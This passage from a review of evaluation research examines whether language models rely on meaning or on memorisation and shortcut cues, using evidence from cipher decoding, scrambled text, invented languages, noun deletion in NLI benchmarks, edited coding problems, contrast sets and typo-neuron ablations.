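GPT-4's average accuracy rose to 32% with the steps, from zero at most shifts without them. The results combined the last three patterns. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25. Going back 25 places is the same as going forward one, so a shift of n requires moving each letter only the smaller of n and 26 − n places. Accuracy peaked at a shift of 13, which should be the hardest because the letters have to move farthest. At that shift, GPT-4 decoded 70 of 100 common words and 26 of 100 nonsense strings. Claude 3 and Llama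 3.1 405B showed similar trends.

Prabhakar and colleagues attribute the peak at 13 to memorisation, but some of it may occur because moving a letter 13 places in either direction gives the same result. They found that GPT-4 sometimes moved letters the right distance in the wrong direction, an error that doesn't change the answer when the shift is 13.

Their comparison of the written steps with the final answers is better evidence of memorisation. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 wrote at least one wrong letter in its steps for 55 of the 100 common words and still gave the right word. It could have done this by correcting "staz" to "stay", as a person might. Such corrections can't explain why it also recovered 19 of the nonsense strings after wrong steps, but only one at a shift of 4. GPT-4 seems to have decoded the familiar cipher more directly, without relying on the steps it had written.

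GPT-4 was nearly perfect at an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic but had trouble applying it to the alphabet. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to work out each letter silently and write an asterisk instead, its accuracy fell to about what it was when it answered directly. They conclude that it combined an error-prone version of the rule with memorised patterns and expectations about the answer.

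### Ciphers and newer models

Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early example. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1-preview decoded 92% of the most likely sentences but only 47% of the least likely. On likely sentences it did about equally well at shifts of 13 and 12, but on less likely ones it did better at 13. Even where accuracy was equal, it used far more tokens at a shift of 12, the less familiar shift.

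In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested GPT-4o separately on real words and nonsense. Each figure is the share of 25 texts that GPT-4o decoded exactly.

| Text | Shift 3 | Shift 6 | Shift 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

GPT-4o may have memorised the coded forms of some real words, but a general preference for likely text could produce much the same difference. The nonsense texts showed no advantage for the familiar shift of 3, although 25 texts are too few to rule out a small one.

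They also asked GPT-4o to write out a full table of letter substitutions before answering. The tables were correct, but the model got only 2% of the real-word texts right at a shift of 9, averaged over encoding and decoding. GPT-4o could evidently state the rule but not apply it reliably in this format.

*CipherBank*, a benchmark by Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), is harder because models have to infer the cipher from three examples and then decode a whole passage without a mistake. At a shift of 13 letters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 83% of the passages, DeepSeek-R1 73% and o1 60%. Claude had the best average over nine ciphers, at 45%. The effect of familiarity seems to differ between models. GPT-4o's score fell from 38% at a shift of 13 to 3% with Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet, while o1's rose from 60% to 79%.

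The passages average 134 characters, which makes the scoring very strict. A model that got each character right 99.5% of the time, with independent errors, would decode only about half of the passages perfectly, compared with about 97% of seven-letter words.

Scores on single words are much higher. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models on 25 seven-letter words at each of the 25 shifts. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini got 98.4% right at its highest effort setting, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o, 44.2% for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. With a different prompt, o3-mini's score fell to 24.6%, mainly because it gave answers in the wrong format.

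The leading models can probably decode a single common word at any shift, since they are much stronger than o3-mini, which dates from early 2025. A model that can run code can decode any text exactly. But success on common words doesn't show that familiarity has stopped mattering, because o1-preview's preference for a shift of 13 had already disappeared on those words. A test for the effect of familiarity would need unlikely answers as well as rare shifts.

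Less standard ciphers remain difficult. *Rashid* (2026) describes a test in which a model received text in real languages disguised by a cipher, along with word meanings and examples. The model averaged 36 on a score of text overlap, mostly by using the supplied meanings and examples. It should have scored close to 61 if it had undone the cipher. When asked to name the hidden language, it consistently guessed English for Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French. Ciphers also matter for safety, because a model that can read an encoded request may not recognise that it should refuse it.

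### Scrambled words

Unlike a cipher, scrambling leaves no fixed rule to reverse. Cao and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could restore scrambled sentences from news published between March and August 2023, which it was unlikely to have memorised. They measured edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Even when they scrambled all the letters in every word, GPT-4's corrections reduced the distance from the original by 95%. The other models they tested did much worse once the first and last letters were moved too.

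GPT-4 could also use the scrambled text to answer questions. On multiple-choice questions about the news, replacing random letters with scrambled text raised its accuracy by 87.8% as much as replacing them with intact text did. On maths word problems, its accuracy fell only from 66.9% to 64.2% when every word in the question was scrambled but the digits were left intact. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 52.8% to 29.9%.

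Some of the news questions may require little reading. In one, the model must pick the golfer who won the 2023 Masters from four options, and the scrambled evidence begins "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". Jon Rahm is the only option named in the evidence, so a program could choose him by matching letters, without knowing what "won" means. The maths problems are a better test, because a model has to recover the relations between the quantities to solve them.

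Sperduti and Moreo found that few words can be confused with another even when the first and last letters move too. Only 1.27% of the distinct words in the British National Corpus are anagrams of another word in it. For the rest, a program that searched a dictionary for the same letters would find only one match.

However, that percentage counts each distinct word once, and many of the ambiguous words are very common, such as "how" and "who". The 13,904 ambiguous words account for about 36 million of the corpus's roughly 100 million words, so a program would have to choose between candidates for about a third of the words in ordinary text. The choice is often easy, as between "with" and the rare word "whit". BERT, again working from an intact sentence, chose correctly 97% of the time.

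A model that knows which words go together could therefore restore a scrambled sentence without working out what the whole sentence claims. GPT-4 may not have done this, but the possibility makes its success weaker evidence of understanding. We can't tell from a model's answers alone how it recovers a scrambled word internally.

### How people read jumbled words

The comparison with human readers often starts from an internet meme claiming that researchers at Cambridge University had found that the order of letters in a word hardly matters as long as the first and last stay in place. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, point out that there was no such research at Cambridge, and test how well people read such text.

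Their readers coped with sentences such as "The boy cuold not slove the probelm so he aksed for help", but more slowly. The blog post *jumbled letters* gives the reading speeds:

| Letters out of order | Words per minute | Slower by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 255 | – |
| Inside the word | 227 | 11% |
| At the end | 189 | 26% |
| At the beginning | 163 | 36% |

The readers also answered comprehension questions fairly well, but they mainly differed in taking longer to read. *Reading without spaces* reports that their eyes rested longer on the words and went back over the text more often. A test that scored only their answers would have missed much of this slowdown, just as o1-preview's accuracy did not show the extra tokens it used at a shift of 12.

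These sentences were much easier than the fully scrambled ones that GPT-4 restored. Cao and colleagues describe full scrambling as hard for people too, but they report scores only for models. If GPT-4 beats most people at this, that doesn't show it understands the sentences better, because a person who can't decode "gnclcinhi" may still know what "clinching" means. Moving the first letter affects human readers a great deal but hardly affected GPT-4, which suggests that the two recover words in different ways.

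### Languages invented for the test

Ciphers and scrambled sentences are still based on ordinary English, so knowing what English is likely helps to decode them. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) instead described invented languages to models and asked them to write in those languages without any examples. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 criticism of language models by Emily Bender and colleagues. The study tests a strong version of that criticism, namely that a model's behaviour comes entirely from superficial regularities, such as which words tend to appear together.

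The researchers designed tasks in which those regularities would usually favour the wrong answer. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a Llama 3 base model, and Qwen3 with and without its "thinking" mode, and ran each task 50 times per model. To check for contamination, they searched eight large training collections for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts.

One set of tasks used letter pairs that are rare in English. The models wrote an ordinary story, then an ordinary story after a prompt that merely listed the pairs, then a story in a language built from the pairs. For each kind of story, the table shows the median share of letter pairs that came from the list, after the researchers removed any text around the story.

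| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed in the prompt | Pairs form the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| Qwen3 with thinking | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |

Seeing the pairs in the prompt was therefore not enough to make the models use them. The Llama base model produced hardly any pairs in either case, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The test shows that the other three models responded to the instructions about the pairs. It doesn't show that their stories meant anything, because the score only counts letter pairs.

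In another task, models had to add an irrelevant verb beside each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". A second version of the instructions added that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning to the main verb. Every model's paired verbs were less similar in meaning under the second version. This result bears more directly on meaning because related verbs usually appear near each other in English text, and the instructions didn't specify which verbs to choose. To avoid related verbs, the models needed some information about which verbs are related.

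The hardest tasks were translations with exact answers. In one, a model had to convert between two invented systems. The ending "-qw" marked the past tense in the first and the future in the second, so copying the endings would change the meaning. The model had to combine about 15 such rules. All the models' answers were closer to the correct one than random strings were, which is a low bar, but Qwen3 with thinking sometimes got the exact answer.

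The other translation task had about 17 rules and used mainly digits and punctuation, and the prompt and answer shared no characters. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3 with thinking had a median score of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama both had 0.

Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models show "meaning-mediated abstraction". The correct outputs are bizarre sequences that would be very unlikely in ordinary text, but they become predictable once you know what the instructions mean. The researchers argue that a model must therefore represent the content of the instructions in some form. They don't claim that this amounts to human-like understanding or reasoning, and they think models can acquire such abstractions by learning statistical patterns.

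The argument works well against the strong view the researchers set out to test, because memorised sentences and common word sequences can't explain an exact translation into a language they had just invented. It works less well against a broader version of pattern coverage, because training could have taught the models general procedures for replacing symbols and following formatting rules. The models might apply these procedures to the translation tasks without representing what the sentences are about. The verb task is harder to explain this way.

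The fall in GPT-4o's score on the second translation task also suggests that surface form still mattered a lot. The model had to preserve the same kinds of relations, such as tense and possession, without the familiar letters and word boundaries. The extra rules and unfamiliar tokens may have caused part of the fall. Qwen3's score fell much less with thinking than without it, so writing out intermediate steps may have helped it keep track of the relations without the usual forms.

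## Checking whether the right answer depended on the meaning

A program that always answered "cygnet" would pass every typo, slang and paraphrase test of the swan question. Its mistakes on other questions would soon reveal the problem, but a slightly better program could answer "cygnet" whenever a question contained something close to the word "swan". It would look accurate and robust on any test that asked only about young swans. To detect this, researchers have to remove or change the question's meaning and see whether the answer changes too.

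| Edit | Question | What a system that uses the meaning should do |
|---|---|---|
| Change the wording | Which word means a swan that has not yet grown up? | Answer "cygnet" |
| Delete the nouns | What do you call a young? | Do no better than a guess |
| Change the meaning | What do you call a male swan? | Answer "cob" |

A robustness score reflects only edits to wording, not to meaning. This matters most when there is no answer key. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of short cases, then asked again after adding distractions such as an unrelated story. The lists changed in length but stayed similar in content, which Kilov and colleagues treat as evidence of moral sensitivity. But a model that listed "harm, honesty and fairness" for every case would be stable too. Stability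 is evidence of moral sensitivity only if the lists also change when a morally relevant fact changes, such as whether someone agreed to take a risk.

### Deleting nouns and shuffling words

Most experiments that remove meaning use natural language inference, where the model judges how a second sentence, the *hypothesis*, relates to a first, the *premise*. In this invented item the right answer is "contradiction":

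| Version | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The keeper fed the swan beside the lake | The keeper never went near the water |
| Without nouns | The fed the beside the | The never went near the |
| Shuffled | swan the beside fed lake keeper the The | near The water never the keeper went |
| Nouns and verbs only | keeper fed swan lake | keeper went water |

Without the nouns, a reader can't tell what the sentences are about. But the word "never" is still there, and people asked to write a false hypothesis often add a negation. A model that has learned this pattern can use "never" as a shortcut cue and correctly guess "contradiction".

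In *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021), Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues shuffled the words of each item in the MNLI benchmark 100 times. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, gave the right label to at least one shuffled version of 98.7% of the items. On a sample of shuffled items that RoBERTa had labelled correctly, two human experts scored 58% and 38%.

Deletion is a good control only when it removes something the answer depends on. A high score afterwards isn't always suspicious, because the remaining words may be enough. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, deleted the nouns from film reviews, which turned one of them into "an unclassifiably awful in - and." That review is still clearly negative. The deletions lowered RoBERTa's accuracy only from 95% to 87%.

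### A gap between two benchmarks

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the experiment in 2026 with eight large language models, plus RoBERTa for comparison. They tested the models on MNLI, for which people wrote hypotheses to fit each label, and on ANLI, for which people tried to write hypotheses that would fool strong models. ANLI therefore has fewer cues to exploit. The table shows retention, which is the share of above-chance performance that remains after all nouns are deleted. The figures are corrected for answer bias, except those for RoBERTa, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7.

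| System | MNLI | ANLI (average of three rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained for the task | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 43% | 38% |

Every system that answers directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Shuffling the words produced a similar gap. The four models that the researchers ran themselves (both OLMo models, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B) kept 32% to 52% on MNLI and 2% to 18% on ANLI. With numerals deleted, these models kept 96% to 98% on MNLI but only 65% to 71% on ANLI.

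Model size made little difference to how well accuracy held up. The two OLMo models were trained on the same data, and the larger one was 10 points more accurate on intact ANLI items, but both kept almost the same share of their accuracy on MNLI when nouns were removed.

The ANLI results suggest that much of these models' robustness to missing words on MNLI comes from the benchmark. But the two benchmarks also draw on different texts, so the comparison can't show by itself why missing words matter so little on MNLI.

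### Memorised items or shortcut cues?

MNLI is old and widely available, so the models may have memorised it and recognised the damaged items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for contamination in three ways:

- *Guessing a hidden word.* Qwen3.8-27B recovered 43% to 70% of hidden words in tasks with two sentences, but mostly by copying them from the other sentence. When the word appeared nowhere else in the item, it recovered 23% to 35%, and did about as well on ANLI as on MNLI.
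- *Measuring surprise.* A model usually gives higher probability to rare words in a text it has seen. By this measure, the text most familiar to OLMo 3 32B was in the first two rounds of ANLI, which use passages from Wikipedia.
- *Searching the training data.* The researchers searched the public pretraining data of the previous OLMo generation for exact sequences of 13 words. They found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round but only 21% of those in MNLI. Long hypotheses from either benchmark rarely appeared.

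The models had therefore seen more of ANLI's source text than of MNLI's, yet they were less robust on ANLI. The researchers also compared items whose premises they had found with items whose premises they hadn't. The drop in performance clearly differed in only 7 of 80 comparisons, where about four would be expected by chance, and the differences went in both directions. Exposure therefore doesn't seem to explain the robustness, although the search would have missed reworded or reformatted copies, so the models may still have seen some of the items.

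To look for shortcut cues, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a *hypothesis-only classifier*, which gives a weight to each word and each pair of neighbouring words in the hypothesis and adds up the weights to predict a label. The classifier has no access to the premise, which is needed to judge whether the hypothesis follows from it, so any accuracy above 33% must come from cues. It scored 54.3% on MNLI and 42% to 43% on ANLI.

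The researchers called an item "easy" if the classifier got it right and "hard" otherwise. If the language models rely on cues similar to the classifier's, they should lose less accuracy on easy items than on hard ones, as long as the perturbation leaves those cues in place. On MNLI, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones when the nouns were missing, 10.2 points less when the words were shuffled and 18.1 points less when the whole premise was missing. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

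The result reversed when the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removes negations such as "not" and "never" along with other function words such as "the" and "of". The same three models lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on easy items than on hard ones. Part of the reason is that scores on easy items started higher. OLMo 3 32B scored 93.6% on intact easy items and 87.4% on intact hard ones. This suggests that the easy items lost their advantage, not that they became harder than the rest.

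### Items that no model could have seen

The clearest evidence comes from 368 new items that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built from sentences in Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. Two models that weren't in the test wrote most of the hypotheses. They followed MNLI's instructions and examples for 168 items, and instructions that ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions, for 148. The other 52 items paired sentences from earlier and later versions of the same article. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items, and the researchers kept only those on which the volunteers' labels matched the intended ones.

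The styles differed as planned. A negation word appeared in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones. The hypothesis-only classifier scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style items and 41.9% on the cue-free items.

If memorisation explained the robustness on MNLI, it should have disappeared on both sets. The table shows what happened instead.

| Model | Without nouns: MNLI style | Without nouns: cue-free | Nouns and verbs only: MNLI style | Nouns and verbs only: cue-free |
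|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% | – | – |

When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones. The result reversed for the seven models that were also tested with only nouns and verbs left in. The invented item shows why. The contradiction in "The keeper never went near the water" depends on "never", which is removed because it is neither a noun nor a verb. A cue-free hypothesis might be "The keeper starved the swan". It is reduced to "keeper starved swan", which still contradicts what is left of the premise, "keeper fed swan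 lake".

The reversal alone doesn't prove that the models were taking a shortcut. Without "never", the hypothesis seems to mean that the keeper did go to the water, so a reader who understood every remaining word would get the item wrong too. The results with the nouns removed are harder to explain this way, because neither style of item makes much sense without nouns, yet the models still did better on the items with cues.

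On the intact cue-free items, the models scored 93% to 98%. A system using only the classifier's cues would score about 42%, and the items were too new to have been memorised. This is strong evidence that the models can work out whether one sentence follows from another when there are few cues. Their success on damaged MNLI items shows that a good score there doesn't require this ability, but it doesn't show that they lack it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a benchmark score neither confirms nor refutes understanding.

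A single volunteer labeled most of the new items, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. Keeping only items with matching labels probably made the set easier. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, so the two styles differ in more than their cues. The models kept 37% to 57% on the cue-free items without nouns, far more than on ANLI, so these items may still contain cues that the instructions didn't rule out.

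### Exceptions and other explanations

The difference between easy and hard MNLI items was clear only in the two OLMo models and Qwen3.8-27B. Among the hosted models, which the researchers queried through a cloud service, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed one only when the premise was missing. Without nouns, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy items than on the hard ones, the opposite of the prediction. Yet all the hosted models lost less on the easy items in the new MNLI-style set, so they can use such cues. Nobody knows why the effect doesn't appear on MNLI itself. The models may have memorised some of MNLI, since the contents of their training data are unknown.

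Grok 4.7 was also the only system that kept about as much on ANLI as on MNLI, possibly because a reasoning model works out what is missing. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined what 12 reasoning models wrote when given only the options of a multiple-choice question. Some of their successes came from recalling facts, eliminating options or inferring the question. In an example from *BenchMarker* (2026), the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could take a shortcut and pick the can because it is the only drink. It could also infer from the fact that the other three don't break down that the question is about recycling, and answer it properly.

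This explanation is only a guess for Grok. Grok's figures come from 400 items per task and are not corrected for answer bias, and on the new items it followed the same pattern as the other models.

Models can also answer correctly after a deletion because they already know the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested five models on yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies a passage of evidence with each question. Without the passage, the models retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so simple cues in the questions can't explain this result. The models probably knew the biology. They may understand the questions, but their answers are little evidence of whether they understood the passages.

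### Editing coding problems

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, edited 50 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They deleted words, replaced ordinary words with technical jargon, or changed the task by swapping a key word, such as "max" for "min". They applied up to ten successive edits to each problem and collected 11,853 programs from six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran every program on the *original* problem's tests, so a pass means the model still solved the original problem.

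| Edit | Passed with the function name visible | Passed with the name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted words | 85% | 65% |
| Jargon | 56% | 46% |
| Swapped word | 46% | 34% |

The 85% figure, for prompts that had reportedly lost 90% of their text, needs some caution. Only three of the six models were tested with deletions. The method as described also doesn't produce a 90% loss, because deleting 10% of the *remaining* text ten times leaves 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original. The prompt also still contained the function's name. A programmer could infer most of what a function should do from a name like "longestPalindrome", so a model could use the name without having memorised the problem. Hiding the name lowered the pass rate by 20 points.

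A similar test with maths problems shows how hard such results are to interpret. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved 82% of the problems in MATH-500, a public benchmark. It still solved 44% when it saw only the first 80% of each problem, and 24% when it saw only the first 60%. This could be a sign of memorisation, but the model may also have guessed the missing text. In *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), Anand found that the last 20% of the text is eight words or fewer in 73% of these problems. On 30 contest problems newer than every model he tested, the models still reproduced the last 20% exactly in 6.2% of cases. But predictability doesn't explain everything. After Anand discounted endings that unrelated models could also complete, one Qwen2.5 model still closely reproduced the missing text of 11% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60%.

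Swapping words tests meaning more directly because it changes the task, yet only 54% of the programs stopped passing the original tests. Reasoning versions of the models were no more responsive to the swaps than the ordinary ones. But a program that failed the original tests didn't necessarily solve the new problem. It could simply be wrong, since the models failed about 8% to 15% of the problems before any edit. Passing the original tests doesn't always mean that the model ignored the change either, because some altered problems may have had the same answers as the originals. The jargon results are even less clear. When "non-space characters" became "non-space phonemes", all the models kept counting pieces of text separated by spaces, as a sensible programmer might.

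Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, avoided this problem by testing programs on the new task. They had GPT-5 change one piece of logic in each problem's reference solution, then write a matching description that stayed close to the original wording. As a control, GPT-5 also reworded each original description without changing the task. The table gives the average loss as a share of the original accuracy.

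| Benchmark | Reworded description, same task | Similar description, different task |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (simple functions) | 0% | 11.8% |
| BigCodeBench (harder tasks) | 5.4% | 45.9% |

The models therefore adapted to most changes in simple tasks, which is hard to explain if they only stored answers. They did much worse on the harder benchmark, BigCodeBench. This probably isn't because the changes made the tasks more difficult, since reviewers judged about as many of the altered tasks easier as harder.

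These failures may occur because the problems are familiar. LeetCode problems and their solutions are all over the web, so a model could easily recognise one and repeat the usual solution. Similarly, in *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), leading models were almost perfect on well-known puzzles but did much worse on altered versions, often because they gave the solution to the original.

Familiarity can also mean having learned a general habit. Zhang and colleagues further trained Llama 3.1 8B on solved BigCodeBench tasks and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose slightly, from 25.9% to 27.6%, but a score that combines failure on altered tasks with similarity to the old solutions more than doubled. The further training hadn't included the test tasks, so the model seems to have become more likely to reuse common kinds of solution, which is closer to pattern coverage than to contamination. Researchers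 could separate the two by making the same edits to problems written after the models' training. If models ignored the swapped words just as often in those problems, memorised problems couldn't be the main cause.

### The paired test

These results suggest testing each question in at least three versions: the original, one with different wording and the same answer, and one with similar wording and a different answer. The model passes only if it gets all three right. For N questions, the score is

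S = (1/N) × the number of questions with f(original) = y, f(reworded) = y and f(changed) = y′,

where f is the model's answer, y is the original right answer, and y′ is the new one, which has to differ from y. A program that always answers "cygnet" scores zero. Guessing among three options scores (1/3)³, or about 4%. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each version right scores 73%, so the three accuracies should appear beside the combined score.

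The parts of this test come from earlier work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) included both "invariance tests", in which the prediction should stay the same, and "directional expectation tests", in which it should change in a specified way. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to make small edits that changed the right answer. One description of a pair of photographs began "Two similarly-colored and similarly-posed chow dogs", and changing "Two" to "Three" made it false. Across ten datasets, models did up to 25% worse on the edited items than on the originals.

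The edits should be small so that shortcut cues stay in place. If "never" appears in both versions of an item, a model that relies on it will give both the same label, and at least one label will be wrong. Large edits might remove the old cue or add a new one that happens to predict the new answer. Gardner and colleagues recommend that experts write the edits by hand, because software that could reliably change the right answer would usually need to be able to do the task already. Roughly 1,000 items took one person about a week.

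Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds of edit on the same models in *LASTINGBENCH*. They used HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions about supplied passages, and had GPT-4o rewrite each question twice, once to keep its meaning and once to contradict it. The models could answer "I don't know" to the contradictory questions, some of which had no answer in the passages.

| Model | Change in accuracy after rewording (points) | Contradictory questions that got the old answer |
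|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | +5 | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +3 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −3 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −7 | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | −7 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −9 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | −12 | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | −12 | 21% |

The models whose answers changed least after rewording were also the most likely to repeat the old answer when the meaning had changed (the correlation between the two columns is about 0.8). Claude 3 Haiku looks much more robust than GPT-4o when judged only by rewording, but some of that steadiness may come from being less sensitive to the question's meaning. The pattern may not hold elsewhere, because there were only eight models and GPT-4o wrote all the questions. Some of the "contradictory" questions may also have kept the same right answer by mistake.

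Gardner and colleagues point out that such tests can reveal a model's mistakes but can't confirm that it would handle every similar edit correctly, because nobody can write and label them all. A model could also pass because it had memorised both answers, such as "cygnet" and "cob". The test is therefore more convincing when it uses new questions about a passage the model hasn't seen, and changes the answer by editing one sentence of that passage.

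## Looking inside the model for a stable meaning

Suppose a model answers "cygnet" when asked for either "a young swan" or "a youneg swan". It may have turned the misspelled word into much the same internal state as the correct one, or it may have processed the two texts quite differently and still reached the same answer. To find out which, researchers can check whether clean and altered texts produce similar internal states, and whether those states affect the answer. The second check matters because a state may contain information that the model never uses.

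A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector for every token, called the token's hidden state. Within a layer, *attention heads* bring in information from other tokens, while each *neuron* computes one number from the token's own vector. The models discussed here process text from left to right, so a token's hidden state can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state.

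### Neurons that respond to typos

Tsuji and colleagues looked for neurons that repair typos. Their word-naming task drew on 62,643 definitions from the dictionary database WordNet, of which they kept the 1,000 or 5,000 that each model answered most confidently. They compared each neuron's activity on the clean, misspelled ("you / neg") and correctly spelled but split ("y / oung") versions, and gave it a score:

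typo score = activity on the misspelled version − the higher of its activities on the clean and split versions

A neuron that responds to any word split into pieces is about as active on the split version as on the misspelled one, so its score is close to zero. The researchers called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores "typo neurons".

They then set these neurons' output to zero, a procedure called *ablation*, and tested the models on definitions they hadn't used in the search. If the typo neurons worked like a separate spellchecker, ablating them should lower accuracy on misspelled definitions but not on clean ones. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy fell on both, from 86% to 73% on misspelled definitions and from 100% to 84% on clean ones. Ablating the same number of random neurons left accuracy at 87% on misspelled definitions and 98% on clean ones.

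The loss on clean text is large enough to explain the whole loss on misspelled text. If ablation makes 16% of answers wrong whether or not there is a typo, accuracy on misspelled definitions should be 0.86 × 0.84, or about 72%. The last column of the table shows this calculation for all ten models.

| Model | Clean, neurons off | Typos, before | Typos, neurons off | Expected from the clean loss alone |
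|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 84% | 86% | 73% | 72% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 93% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 73% | 69% | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87% | 90% | 79% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 94% | 80% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84% | 92% | 71% | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86% | 92% | 80% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 92% | 95% | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93% | 96% | 85% | 89% |

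Only four models, three of them from the Qwen family, lost noticeably more on misspelled text than general damage would explain. Even in these models, the extra loss was 4 to 6 points, and it may have arisen because misspelled questions are already harder, so damage is more likely to make the model answer them wrongly.

Tsuji and colleagues suggest that typo neurons also help with general grammar or word structure. This is plausible, because a model has to assemble words from pieces in ordinary text too. Robustness to typos would then be partly a by-product of processing ordinary text, rather than a separate skill learned from misspelled text. This counts a little against the idea that a model simply stores each common misspelling as an extra word. But it doesn't show that the neurons carry meaning, because they could be handling spelling and grammar in both cases. The random neurons are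 also a weak control, because the typo neurons were chosen for being unusually active, and setting an active neuron to zero changes more than doing the same to one that was nearly idle.

Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their search can't distinguish neurons that fix typos from neurons that typos disturb. In Gemma 2 2B, typo neurons in the middle layers were more common when the model got the answer wrong. In all three Gemma models, typo neurons between about 20% and 40% of the way through the layers were more common when the model got the answer right. Because other research suggests that layers at that depth combine information from the wider text, they conclude that context is central to repairing typos.

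They looked in a similar way for "typo heads", the attention heads whose behaviour changed most when there was a typo, and found that these heads spread their attention more widely in response. For the definition "not refined or pbrocessed" (the answer is "unrefined"), one head in Gemma 2 9B seemed to link the damaged word to words with related meanings. Another marked sentence boundaries and seemed to be disrupted by the typo. Switching off typo heads in Gemma 2 27B lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions from 95% to 67%, but switching off random heads lowered it to 33%, so the typo heads can't be especially important there. Switching off typo heads did more harm than switching off random ones only in some smaller models.

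### Rebuilding words from their letters

In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested the role of context more directly by removing it. They chose words of at least ten letters that the tokenizer keeps as one token, and scrambled some or all of the letters between the first and the last. "Relationship", for example, became "relatinioshp". They also replaced between none and all of the surrounding words with blanks. They tested the 25 resulting combinations of scrambling and context on Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters.

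Wei and colleagues compared the hidden state of the original word with that of the last piece of the scrambled word in each layer. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The scrambled word started out unrelated to the original and generally became more similar from layer to layer. With a quarter of the inner letters scrambled, the two were almost identical by the end. With all of them scrambled, the similarity reached only about 0.5. Removing the context made hardly any difference, even for fully scrambled words. They conclude that the models rebuild words mainly from their letters, unlike people, who rely more on context when a word is badly damaged.

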